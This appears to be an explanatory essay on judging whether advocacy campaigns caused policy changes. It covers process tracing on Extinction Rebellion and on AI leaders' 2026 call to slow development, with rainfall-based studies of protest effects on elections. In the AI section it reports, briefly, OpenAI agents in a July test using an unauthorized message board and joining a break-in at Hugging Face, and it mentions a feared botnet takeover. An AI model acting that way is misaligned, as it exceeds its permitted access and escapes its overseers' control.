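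*A case for nonviolent protest* (Ozden, 2021) credits XR with a large part in the declaration and a smaller part in the law. The evidence for the declaration is fairly strong. MPs held two climate debates straight after the April protests, one with Extinction Rebellion in its title, and the declaration followed within about a week. It committed the government to no spending, so MPs didn't need months to prepare. Ozden overstates the case in arguing that nobody was asking for an emergency declaration before XR, since Darebin council in Melbourne had declared one in 2016. But XR made the demand famous in Britain, and it very probably helped bring about the declaration.

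The net-zero law is harder to attribute to XR. If XR caused ministers to consider the target at all, they must have started after its protests began. But ministers asked their statutory advisers, the Committee on Climate Change, for advice on a net-zero date on 15 October 2018, a week after a stark report from the UN's climate science panel and about two weeks before XR's first protest. The broad claim therefore fails a hoop test. The law's most distinctive feature, its 2050 date, also matches the committee's recommendation of 2 May 2019 rather than XR's demand.

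The protests may still have made ministers act on the advice sooner than they otherwise would have. Ozden suggests they acted one to three years sooner. The best evidence is the testimony of two civil servants, one of them in the business department, which ran climate policy. Both were confident that XR had raised the government's ambition. According to one anecdote, the department commissioned an internal report after the April protests on how hard it would be to reach net zero by 2025. XR was almost alone in demanding that date, so the report is hard to explain without XR. But neither official had worked directly on the policies in question, and Ozden was writing more than a year after the conversations. The report shows only that officials considered XR's date, which ministers then declined to adopt.

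A cabinet paper urging ministers to legislate before the summer because of the protests would be conclusive evidence, but nobody has produced one. Other influences could also explain the hurry, including the school strikes, David Attenborough's climate documentaries and pressure from opposition parties. The UK's role as host of the COP26 climate summit is a weaker explanation because the UN named the host only in September 2019, although the bid may have mattered earlier.

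It seems more likely than not that XR made it easier for ministers to agree to the law quickly. This narrow claim replaced a broad one that failed, which is a reason for caution about claiming more. TASO advises that the more people modify an explanation to fit awkward facts, the more they need fresh evidence for the new version. Without it, they have little more than the order of events, and mistaking sequence for cause is probably the most common error in this kind of work. The law came two months after XR's biggest protests, but it also came eight weeks after the committee's recommendation.

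### What Ozden's estimate depends on

Ozden went further and estimated how many tonnes of greenhouse gases XR had averted for each pound it spent. The estimate took about 25 hours to make and covers July 2018 to May 2019, when XR spent £503,513. Ozden had worked for XR and a sister group for two years and warned readers about motivated reasoning.

For each policy change, Ozden estimated the emissions it would avert, multiplied that by XR's share of the credit, and divided the result by XR's spending. Ozden set the shares by judgement, considering how many other groups were working on the issue, whether the timing fitted, whether XR had started the campaign or joined it, and whether the government would have acted anyway.

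| Policy change | XR's share of the credit | Tonnes averted per pound (low, central, high) |
|---|---|---|
| Councils moving their net-zero dates from 2050 to 2030 | 10–50% | 0.2, 31, 340 |
| National target of a 78% cut by 2035 | 1–10% | 0.1, 1.7, 4.3 |
| National net-zero target for 2050 | 5–20% | 0.0, 6.0, 24 |

For the 2050 target, the calculation assumes that without XR, Britain would have had a 5 percent chance of reaching net zero two years late. Ozden's overall estimate was 16 tonnes per pound, 12 times the figure for the Clean Air Task Force, a climate charity that many effective altruists recommend. The 90 percent confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.4 to 32, so XR may have been less cost-effective than the charity.

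The estimate of tonnes averted per pound is proportional to the share of credit given to XR. If XR deserves 30 percent of the credit for the councils' pledges, it averted 31 tonnes per pound. At 3 percent the figure is 3.1 tonnes, and at 1 percent it is about one tonne, roughly the Clean Air Task Force's central figure of 1.09. XR would therefore still do better than the Task Force on the councils' pledges if its true share were a tenth of the 30 percent assumed, provided everything else were right. On the 2035 target, it would lose its advantage if its true share were a little over a third lower than Ozden assumed.

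The rest of the calculation may not be right, though. It assumes that a council's pledge is a good guide to its later emissions and that half the councils succeed by 2040. It also depends on how much of an area's emissions a council can influence, which Ozden put at 2 to 38 percent. It leaves out the value of volunteers' time, which was most of what went into XR. The evidence that XR influenced the councils is suggestive. No British council had declared a climate emergency before XR's launch, and by September 2019, 149 had net-zero dates of 2030 or sooner. Councils in places with strong XR groups tended to pledge early. But as Ozden acknowledges, greener towns produce both keen councils and keen activists.

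The more basic problem is that the calculation would be the same whether the true share was 3 percent or 30 percent. Ozden was honest to cut the shares well below their first values after feedback from readers, but had no observations to show how far to cut them. The estimate is best read as showing what someone would have to believe for XR to be a good investment.

People also misuse such shares by adding them up. Suppose four evaluators separately study XR, the school strikes, the opposition parties and the Committee on Climate Change, and each gives their subject 30 percent of the credit. A funder who adds the results will count 120 percent of the emissions averted. As with the export ban, each figure may be defensible on its own, but anyone who wants a total has to divide the tonnes among the groups so that each tonne is counted only once.

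### Judging the advocates instead of the campaign

Tracing takes weeks and produces a verdict on one decision. In their Stanford Social Innovation Review essay, Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a policy writer, argue that causes in politics are too unclear for anyone to evaluate single projects, so funders should mostly judge the advocates themselves over many years. They value strategic capacity, meaning the ability to notice political changes early, understand the opposition and adapt. Their ideal evaluator works like an intelligence analyst, who cultivates informants, knows which of them exaggerate, and relies on trained judgement. Such an evaluator would ask which groups their peers trust and which ones policymakers take seriously.

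Luck can make some groups look more skilled than others. Imagine 100 equally skilled groups that each run three campaigns, with a 10 percent chance of winning each one. About 27 groups will win at least once, and funders may well mistake them for the more skilled ones. Only about three will win twice or more. Judging groups over many campaigns therefore reduces the effect of luck, but few groups run enough campaigns to reduce it much.

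Their description of advocates as adaptable is less well supported. Buffardi and colleagues, who had spent five years working with advocacy initiatives in rich and poor countries, observed that advocates change tactics less than evaluators assume. A group that is good at publicity can't quickly start bringing lawsuits, and a group that believes in citizen participation may refuse to switch to elite lobbying even if lobbying works better. Organisations also tend to use all their tactics at once instead of trying each in turn and keeping the best. Experienced advocates did adapt, but mostly by changing whom they approached and how they framed the argument. So a funder who backs a group for its general skill may find that the skill was specific to one stage of one campaign.

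Reputation is also an unreliable guide. The essay describes how MoveOn, an American group that asks its members for many small actions, met scepticism for years because it didn't look like a proper membership organisation. A funder who asked around would probably have passed it over. XR had no record when it launched. Teles and Schmitt illustrate strategic capacity mostly with organisations that had already succeeded, so their examples don't show that anyone could have identified these groups beforehand. A fairer test would have evaluators rate a set of groups today, seal the ratings, and compare them with the groups' results in ten years.

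Lynn and colleagues reject the premise that causes cannot be identified in complicated political settings. They cite a study of 25 local collaborations on social problems, in which evaluators visited eight sites and used process tracing to test whether the collaborations had contributed to changes in the population. They argue that funders who settle for descriptions never find out whether their own assumptions are wrong. They are surely right that a judgement of skill needs evidence. If nobody has checked what a group contributed to any decision, its reputation may come from victories that others won. A sensible compromise would be to judge the group over the long run but trace two or three episodes in detail, chosen by an outsider and including at least one defeat.

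### What the campaign against GM crops can teach AI protesters

Campaigners also study old movements to choose new tactics. When AI protests had barely begun, one researcher examined the European protests against genetically modified (GM) crops to see whether protests could bring about an American pause in AI development. The researcher spent 70 to 80 hours reading about GM crops and surveyed six historians, but spent only about ten hours on what the history meant for AI. The researcher disclosed having taken part in AI protests.

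The campaign against GM crops looks like an encouraging case for people who want to pause AI. Powerful companies sold these new, profitable crops, and no disaster had shown them to be dangerous. Yet between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients, several governments banned crops that the EU had approved, and in 1999 the EU stopped approving new ones for several years. The protests were often small and theatrical, and the researcher found no protest in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. The case is less encouraging mainly because GM protesters had allies in government, including Green parties, while no party in power wanted to pause AI.

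The dates allow other explanations. The mad cow disease crisis broke in March 1996, and scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. Neither had anything to do with GM food, but both could have made Europeans more suspicious of what scientists and farmers were doing. The study treats them as trigger events that activists exploited. Opinion might also have turned without the activists, and to find out one would have to compare countries that had the same scares but different amounts of protest. The study also links the fall in European field trials, from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, to activists who destroyed test crops. But a company has little reason to test a crop that it can't get approved, so the halt in approvals may explain much of the fall. (The researcher advised AI protesters against sabotage in any case.)

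Choosing a famous success to study creates a further bias. Suppose that 100 movements try to stop a technology and ten succeed. If nine of the ten winners and 81 of the 90 losers held small, eye-catching protests, then movements that held them succeeded 10% of the time, the same rate as movements that didn't. But people seldom write histories of the losers, and someone who studied only the winners could conclude that the protests helped.

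The GM case offers one comparison with a failure, in the United States, where growers were planting more than 70 million hectares of GM crops by 2018, against less than 0.1 million in Europe. The study attributes much of the difference to Europe's decentralised decisions, which let a few national governments block approvals for everyone. That lesson is more useful than the fact that European protesters won, but it is discouraging for AI campaigners. If a single American state restricted the training of new models, it might only persuade companies to move. The lesson about consumer pressure also applies poorly to AI. Supermarkets gave way because shoppers could easily buy something else, whereas AI developers were already accepting large losses in the hope of later gains.

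Ozden's argument has the same bias, which Ozden partly admits. Ozden draws on Martin Luther King's organisation, the AIDS campaigners of ACT UP and the Serbian movement Otpor, but describes such highly effective groups as exceptions. Ozden also uses XR as a proxy for other high-impact groups, while acknowledging that it may be an outlier. This matters a great deal to anyone considering funding a new group, because if one new group in 20 matched XR's 16 tonnes per pound and the other 19 spent as much and achieved nothing, the average would be 0.8 tonnes, below the Clean Air Task Force's figure.

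The case is evidence about how protesters can stop a technology, whether or not they were right to. The researcher accepts that scientists generally consider GM crops safe, and a critic complained that the study ignored the harm done by overregulating them.

### The opposition a campaign provokes

An investigator who traces how a campaign led to a victory can easily miss how it also led to a backlash. Ozden listed several possible harms from XR, including polarisation, lost sympathy and fatalism about the climate, and judged most of them marginal. The figures include none of these harms, so the estimate of tonnes per pound reflects only XR's benefits.

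Opponents often respond to a campaign's early successes. Teles and Schmitt warn that a small victory can alert opponents and make later change harder, and can also let politicians feel they have dealt with the problem. They give the example of American doctors and policy experts who spent decades building professional support for comparing the effectiveness of medical treatments. Nobody had built public support, and opponents successfully described the idea as "death panels". An evaluator who stopped once the profession was persuaded would have recorded a success. Buffardi and colleagues suggest starting the timeline years before the campaign. It should also continue for some years after the result.

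The choice of witnesses matters just as much. Suppose a campaign persuades 12 MPs to support a bill, but the publicity prompts an industry group to lobby other MPs, eight of whom turn against the bill. An evaluator who interviews only the bill's supporters would credit the campaign with 12 votes, although its net gain was four. The evaluator can discover the eight lost votes only by talking to MPs who voted no.

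## A worked example: why AI company leaders called for slower development in 2026

An investigator can also try process tracing on an event so recent that few private records are public. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down, and the leaders of three rival companies agreed within nine hours. Campaigners had been asking for something similar since 2023, so they have reason to ask whether they helped.

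### What the four leaders said

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei added that pacing did not mean they would stop training models.

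*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the order of the replies. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed early that afternoon "that we need to pace the frontier". In the evening Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed working through. None of these replies contains a vow, although Berkowitz concluded that the moguls had "vowed to limit themselves". Nobody named a speed, a date or a model to hold back. Altman did announce that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. That might cost its investors money, but it does not limit OpenAI's research.

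On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing in general. AI leaders had not come round to supporting a pause. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

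Two of the four had also held their view for months. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good and Amodei said he would prefer it, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Both insisted that they couldn't slow down alone. On 4 June Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The events of that summer therefore can't explain why Amodei and Hassabis favoured a slower pace. The open questions are why Amodei moved from a preference to a public demand, why he did it in September, and why Altman and Musk joined. Musk's reply is the most surprising. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, that "Elon Musk would never slow down", which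 may still prove true of Musk's conduct.

### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Hassabis and Amodei express a preference for slower development |
| 21 March | Protesters march to AI companies in San Francisco |
| 4 June | Anthropic asks for an option to slow or pause |
| 11 July | Protesters march again in San Francisco |
| 14 July | Hassabis proposes a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown |
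| July | OpenAI's agents break into another company during a test |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 AI company employees publish a letter |
| Early September | An Anthropic employee resigns over safety, and members of Congress demand action on AI |
| **12 September** | **Amodei calls for a slowdown, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis agree** |
| 3 November | US midterm elections |
| 18 November | The Future of Life Institute publicises a statement against Anthropic |
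| 30 November | Amodei proposes legislation |

Nothing that happened after 12 September can have caused the September call. Later documents can still show what people knew or wanted before the call, and people can react to an election before it takes place.

### Faster research and the July break-in

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Evidence from Anthropic suggests that this acceleration was real. In June the company reported that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into its systems. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), the evaluator METR used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about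 twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Amodei couldn't have read that report in September, but he could see his own company's figures.

His second reason was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

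People often use a frightening incident to illustrate a conclusion they had already reached, so one way to check whether the break-in changed Anthropic's position is to compare what the company proposed before and after it. In June Anthropic had already said that a pause would need some credible way to show that laboratories had slowed. In September Amodei proposed evaluators who would work inside each company, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He suggested METR, which had published its investigation of the break-in 17 days earlier. The incident seems to have influenced his proposal, although he also cited banking supervisors as a precedent and may have got the idea from them.

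The same comparison suggests that the break-in mattered less to Hassabis. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes his July proposal for a body modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers. Companies would share new models with this body 30 days before launch, Semafor reported, and it could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. Since Hassabis had already published this proposal, he would probably have endorsed Amodei's essay in September even without the break-in.

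### The employees' letter

The letter of 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and later had 1,171. ABC7 Los Angeles' headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), overstates the request, because the employees asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown. ABC7 also linked the letter to the OpenAI incident, but the letter mentions only the automation of research and the competition that keeps any company from slowing alone.

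Amodei took his title from the letter and linked to its website, so the letter almost certainly influenced how he presented his plan. The World Bank's evaluators hoped to find this kind of distinctive wording when they compared drafts. It would normally be good evidence that 1,100 employees had persuaded their bosses.

But Amodei had signed the letter himself, as had OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and at least four of Anthropic's other co-founders, including Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. The shared wording is what we would expect if executives and staff already agreed and the letter was their joint project. An investigator would need other evidence to show that staff pressured executives, such as an executive who refused to sign at first or staff who threatened to leave.

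The letter may have had more effect on the other companies. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that AI developers might need to coordinate. An executive who fears being the only one to slow down can learn from such a letter that senior people at rival companies are worried too. This could help explain why Altman replied so quickly, although he didn't mention the letter.

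Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reports that an Anthropic employee resigned only days before Amodei published his essay, saying industry leaders were "gambling with our lives". The resignation may have hastened publication, but it can hardly have produced the argument, since Amodei wrote that he had become convinced over several months and Anthropic had published much of the reasoning in June.

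Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) notes that hours before Amodei's essay appeared, Bloomberg had reported that Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down. Altman's post is therefore misleading, because it reads as though Amodei had persuaded him. Either both men were responding to the same events or they had already talked, though nobody has produced evidence that they had. Amodei observed that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult, so executives who had talked would have had reason to keep quiet about it.

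### Voters and Congress

Berkowitz suggests instead that the companies wanted to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. The midterm elections were 51 days away and data centres were unpopular. Members of Congress were begging Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems.

If executives were trying to head off Congress, they would have acted when the threat grew, acted together, and asked for milder rules than Sanders did. They did all three, and the timing fits this explanation better than any other except the resignation. But an executive who sincerely feared fast AI and thought a ban was wrong would also have asked for milder rules. Amodei had advocated regulation since at least 2023, when he testified to the Senate, and in June he complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that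 political institutions were slow. He therefore wanted rules without pressure from Congress, though that pressure may have persuaded him to ask again that week. It may also have made it easier for Altman and Musk to agree.

Pressure from the White House is a weaker explanation. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June and let it restore them on 1 July. That must have been a far greater shock than a speech in Congress, but Amodei's essay did not appear until ten weeks after the models were restored. President Trump had also dismissed calls for regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

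The elections are more directly relevant to the November proposals. Democrats won both houses of Congress and were due to take over in January, so late November was a sensible time to publish an outline for a bill. Terry (2026) reported the next day, in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, that the reception outside Anthropic was chilly.

### Commercial interest

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, responded to the September call by challenging OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means companies bend regulation to their own benefit, for example by getting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

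Sacks deserves credit for stating a test in advance, but the test is a poor one. Anthropic had already argued that a pause by one laboratory would only "change who the front-runner is", in the words of the journalist Jason Hiner, quoted in Downes's (2026) commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A company that believed this would refuse to slow down alone, and so would a cynical one. Only a costly slowdown by one company would distinguish them, and that would be evidence against Sacks's charge.

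Anthropic did accept embedded evaluators, which means giving up some secrecy but hardly slows its work. Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without losing commercial advantage, which would appeal to a leading company whatever its motives. Giansiracusa doubted that even the June appeal was genuine. A warning to investors can also impress them, and Stokel-Walker points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only days before the appeal.

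The harshest version of this argument appeared two months after the call. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) publicised a statement whose signatories want to "curb Anthropic's political influence". They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, Nobel laureates and Fields medallists. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, accused the company of warning the public about self-improving AI while boasting to investors that it was a "competitive advantage". The institute added that earlier in 2026 Anthropic had abandoned its promise to pause unsafe development, and that a leaked draft of the company's proposed bill would weaken state laws.

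The institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023 and funds PauseAI, so it isn't neutral. Its list is still useful, because a company's filings and draft bills are better evidence of its interests than its chief executive's essays. If the draft does weaken state laws, that supports the idea that commercial interest shaped what Anthropic asked for. It wouldn't show that Amodei's fears were false, since people can sincerely hold beliefs that also serve their interests.

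It is unclear whether the statement influenced the November proposals, which came 12 days later. Amodei's proposal for legal speed limits on self-improving AI looks like a concession to the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, who had demanded that Anthropic stop pursuing it and push for binding legislation. But Amodei had already written in September that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all", so he could have arrived at speed limits without the institute's prompting.

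### Outside protest and the conditional pause

Protesters marched to the companies' offices before September. The campaign Stop The AI Race called marches in San Francisco on 21 March and 11 July. Trazzi, the organiser, expected about 200 people from 13 groups at the second. The marchers asked for a conditional pause, in which a company commits to halt frontier development if its main competitors do the same. The novelist Robin Sloan admired this demand and wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he wouldn't have joined a march against AI in general.

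Amodei's essay does not include the marchers' distinctive demand, which we might expect to find there if the marches had influenced him directly. He asked for coordinated limits on speed and ruled out a halt, and he mentioned the 2023 campaign for a pause only to say that the idea had made little sense at the time. Protest could have worked indirectly, by persuading employees who then signed the July letter. An investigator could ask a sample of the signatories, but nobody seems to have done so.

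The protesters can more plausibly claim credit for a narrower result. In September 2025, during his hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, Trazzi asked Hassabis to state publicly that the company would halt frontier development if all the other major AI companies agreed to. Hassabis later said something similar in an interview, which took place in Davos on 20 January 2026, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause, to let regulation and society catch up, if all the other big companies were willing. He replied, "I think so." New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the writer Robert Wright.

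Hassabis offered less than Trazzi had asked for. He said what he would advocate, but not what his company would do. He also made the condition much harder to meet, because he thought a pause was no use unless "the whole world agrees" on at least some minimum standards.

Stop The AI Race (2026) took the answer as proof that "public pressure works". This is possible, since the answer came four months after the request. But a journalist asked the question, and nobody has shown that Chang got it from Trazzi or that Hassabis had the hunger strike in mind. Hassabis told Chang that he had already said publicly that he wanted something similar, an international research centre modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. Wright adds that the answer was easy to give because nobody expected all the rivals to agree.

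The answer is weak evidence of the protest's influence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an investigator initially sees a 20 percent chance that the request influenced Hassabis. If he would have given Chang this answer 70 percent of the time after being influenced and 60 percent of the time otherwise, hearing it raises that chance only to about 23 percent (0.14 / 0.62). An email in which Hassabis's staff prepared him for Trazzi's question would raise it much further.

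Campaigners found the answer useful, whatever produced it. PauseAI (2026) cited it at the February march in London and called on the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to match it. Stop The AI Race took the same request to Musk, Altman and Amodei in March. The group was less careful in reporting a remark Amodei had made at Davos. In its March announcement, it said he was ready to meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause. When it announced the second march, it said only that he would "figure something out" if the two of them were the only ones in the race. Trazzi himself warned before the July march that what chief executives expect to do is not a commitment.

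By that standard the demand has failed so far. In September none of the four promised a conditional pause, and in November Amodei rejected pausing, which made such a promise from Anthropic look less likely. After the September call, Stop The AI Race changed its target and its demand. It announced a march to ask San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to enforce a pause within the city.

### How strong the case is for each cause

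The judgements below concern Amodei's essay unless otherwise stated. Musk gave no reasons in his reply, so there is almost nothing to test in his case. The judgements do not divide up the credit.

| Possible cause | Did it contribute to the September call? | Missing evidence that could change the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI research | Very probably | A draft of the plan from before the summer |
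| The Hugging Face break-in | Very probably, to the timing and the choice of evaluators | A draft from before July with the same evaluators in it |
| The employees' letter | Almost certainly to the wording; possibly to the rivals' agreement | Who wrote the letter, and when executives joined |
| The resignation at Anthropic | Possibly, to the date | When Amodei decided to publish |
| Public opinion | Possibly, mostly through Congress | Companies' private polling and what executives made of it |
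| Government pressure | Probably, to the timing and to the rivals' agreement | Contacts between companies and Congress in early September |
| Commercial interest | Probably, to the form of the proposals; unproven as the main motive | Board papers and early drafts of the bill |
| Outside protest | Probably not directly; possibly through employees | Testimony from people who signed the July letter |

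## Estimating the effect of protests from chance differences in weather

Tracing documents and witnesses works well for studying a single decision. When a movement holds rallies in hundreds of places on the same day, researchers can instead compare those places to estimate how many votes the rallies changed.

Comparing places that had protests with places that didn't is misleading, because protests tend to happen where support is already high or rising. *The Impact of the Women's March on the U.S. House Election* (Larreboure and González, 2021) describes how American counties that held a march in January 2017 differed from those that didn't. Counties with marches had given Hillary Clinton 55 percent of their votes two months earlier, against 42 percent elsewhere, and they had more graduates and immigrants. Researchers can adjust for income, education and past votes, but not for things nobody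 measured, such as how angry people were that winter.

Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How Protests Can Swing Elections* (2018) describes research on House elections from 1960 to 1990. A wave of liberal protest in a district was associated with a 2 percent higher vote share for the Democrat and a 6 percent lower one for the Republican, but some of those districts may have been turning against the Republicans anyway.

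Some researchers have therefore looked for natural experiments, in which chance determines who is exposed to something. They usually use rain, because it keeps people at home whatever their politics.

### How the rainfall method works

The best-known example concerns the Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and big government. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its first large national rallies on 15 April 2009, the deadline for tax returns. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used that day's rain to estimate how the rallies affected the House elections of November 2010.

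They first divided 2,758 counties into 588 that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain on the day of the rally and 2,170 that had less. Rainy parts of America differ from deserts in many ways besides rain, so they compared counties with a similar chance of rain on an April day, based on records from 1980 to 2008. The remaining difference was whether it happened to rain on the day of the rally.

Next they measured attendance, which averaged about 0.16 percent of a county's population. Rain lowered it by 0.082 percentage points, or roughly half. In the elections a year and a half later, the Republican share of the vote was 1.55 points lower where it had rained.

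If the rain mattered only because it kept protesters away, the missing protesters explain the missing votes, and dividing one by the other gives the effect of attendance:

1.55 / 0.082 ≈ 19

The unrounded figure is 18.81, so if another 1 percent of a county's population had protested, the Republican share would have been almost 19 points higher. A rally that large would have been enormous by Tea Party standards. More realistically, 100 extra protesters in a county of 100,000 people would have raised the Republican share by about 1.9 points.

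Each extra protester brought the Republicans about 12 or 13 votes. Democratic votes hardly changed, which suggests the rallies did more to bring out Republicans than to convert Democrats. Madestam and colleagues think the rallies did this by building local groups. Counties without rain had much larger rallies the next April and about 13 percent more Tea Party organisers in 2010. In a survey shortly before the election, an average of 12 percent of people strongly supported the movement, and the share was about 6 percentage points higher in dry districts than in rainy ones.

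### Two conditions and how to check them

The method works only if the weather changes turnout by enough to measure, which researchers can check with attendance figures. The weather on the day must also have no connection with later votes except through the number of protesters, and nobody can prove this.

The second condition can fail in several ways. Rain might make a rally miserable for the people who come, so that fewer of them stay involved. It might also keep reporters away. Madestam and colleagues found that local newspapers in rainy areas ran about one fewer Tea Party article in the week of the rallies, a drop of 20 to 25 percent. If the articles won votes directly, the 19-point figure overstates the effect of the extra protesters. The 1.55-point gap between dry and rainy counties is a safer estimate because it includes every way that good weather at a rally affected the vote.

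Other critics worry that weather may affect elections in ways that have nothing to do with protest. Casanueva (2024), in *From the Street to the Polls*, studied Spain's 15M movement, where hot weather cut attendance at marches by about half. Casanueva acknowledges that weather can also affect elections through economic activity, health and migration. The political scientist Jonathan Mellon has catalogued well over a hundred variables that researchers have linked to weather, which is a problem for the whole field. If one team uses rain to show that farm incomes change votes, and another uses it to show that protests do, each finding casts doubt on the other, because the method requires rain to affect votes only through the factor being studied.

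Researchers usually defend this method by arguing that one wet day doesn't change a farmer's income for the year. Casanueva used only the weather on the exact day of the march, five months before the first election in the study. This rules out many of the slower ways weather could affect votes other than through protest turnout, but not the possibility that rain kept reporters indoors.

Researchers can test the defence by rerunning the whole calculation with the rain from a placebo date, a day when no rally took place. If rain affects votes through farming, or if rainy counties happened to be drifting away from the Republicans, rain on other days should appear to change votes too.

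Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis using rainfall on 627 placebo dates, all in April between 1980 and 2008. For the Republican vote share, 3.7 percent of these dates produced a larger fall than the real date did, and 9.1 percent produced a larger change in either direction. The results are more convincing across all their outcomes combined, where no placebo date produced a larger effect in the expected direction. They also found that rain in April 2009 did not predict votes in 2008, before the rallies existed.

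Placebo dates also help because neighbouring counties are not independent observations. One storm can soak all 88 counties in Ohio. If Ohio's Republicans then do badly because of a local factory closure, a careless analyst will count 88 cases of rain followed by a bad result, although there was only one storm and one closure. Suppose that the weather that day came in blocks of 50 counties, and that the counties in each block also voted alike. The 2,758 counties would contain only about 55 independent observations. The true standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved an estimate, would be about seven times (the square root of 50) the one calculated by treating every county as independent.

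Researchers correct for this by treating the counties of a state as a group, or by assuming that two counties resemble each other less the farther apart they are. Madestam and colleagues did both, and also dropped each state in turn to check whether the result depended on any one of them. The placebo dates test these corrections, since storms on those days were just as large. By the usual formula, chance would produce a gap in vote share as big as theirs about 3 percent of the time. The placebo dates put that figure at 9.1 percent, which suggests that the corrections were not quite enough.

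### The Women's March

About three million people joined the Women's March on 21 January 2017, and rain did not predict where they turned out. Larreboure and González therefore used an algorithm to choose the best predictor from 50 weather measures. It selected unusual warmth, which lowered attendance. They suggest that people had other things to do outdoors on a mild January day, which is plausible but is an explanation they thought of after seeing the result.

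They estimated that when an additional 1 percent of a county's population marched, the vote share of women candidates in the 2018 House elections rose by 9.62 points. Republican and Democratic women both gained, but the Democrats' overall vote share did not detectably change.

The checks are less reassuring than those for the Tea Party study. Warmth on the same date in the six previous years did not predict women's vote share, as the method requires. But warmth in January 2016 did predict attendance at the march a year later, in the opposite direction from warmth on the day, and had a larger apparent effect on 2018 turnout. The paper's finding that the march raised turnout is therefore doubtful. The result for women candidates also depends on the statistical adjustments. When Larreboure and González used the Tea Party study's adjustments plus some of their own, the estimate barely moved,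 at 9.54, but its standard error doubled to 6.84, so zero cannot be ruled out.

They also calculated that the result for women could be due to chance if the weather's direct effect on votes were at least 18 percent of the measured effect. But the numbers in their appendix (2.6 out of 4.96) give 52 percent, so the result may be more robust than they thought.

The effect on women's vote share is also hard to interpret because women can win votes only where a woman is standing, and parties choose candidates by district, not by county. Moresi's *The Impact of the 2017 Women's March on Female Political Representation* compared places by their distance from the marches. Conservative women stood in Republican primaries in greater numbers near marches but won no extra seats. Democratic women did win more seats, but Moresi attributes this to their party's coordination, which did not depend on distance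 from a march. Part of the effect on women's vote share could therefore have come from who stood for election rather than a change in what voters wanted.

### Earth Day

Americans held the first Earth Day on 22 April 1970, with demonstrations across the country. In *Every Day Is Earth Day*, Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) found that people in places with unusually bad weather that day were less supportive of environmental protection 10 to 20 years later. The difference was clearest among people who had been of school age in 1970. Among those under 20 at the time, support was about 1.7 percentage points lower in fairly wet places than in fairly dry ones (standard error 0.62). Among people of all ages, the gap was about 0.9 points (standard error 0.53), which is small enough to be due to chance.

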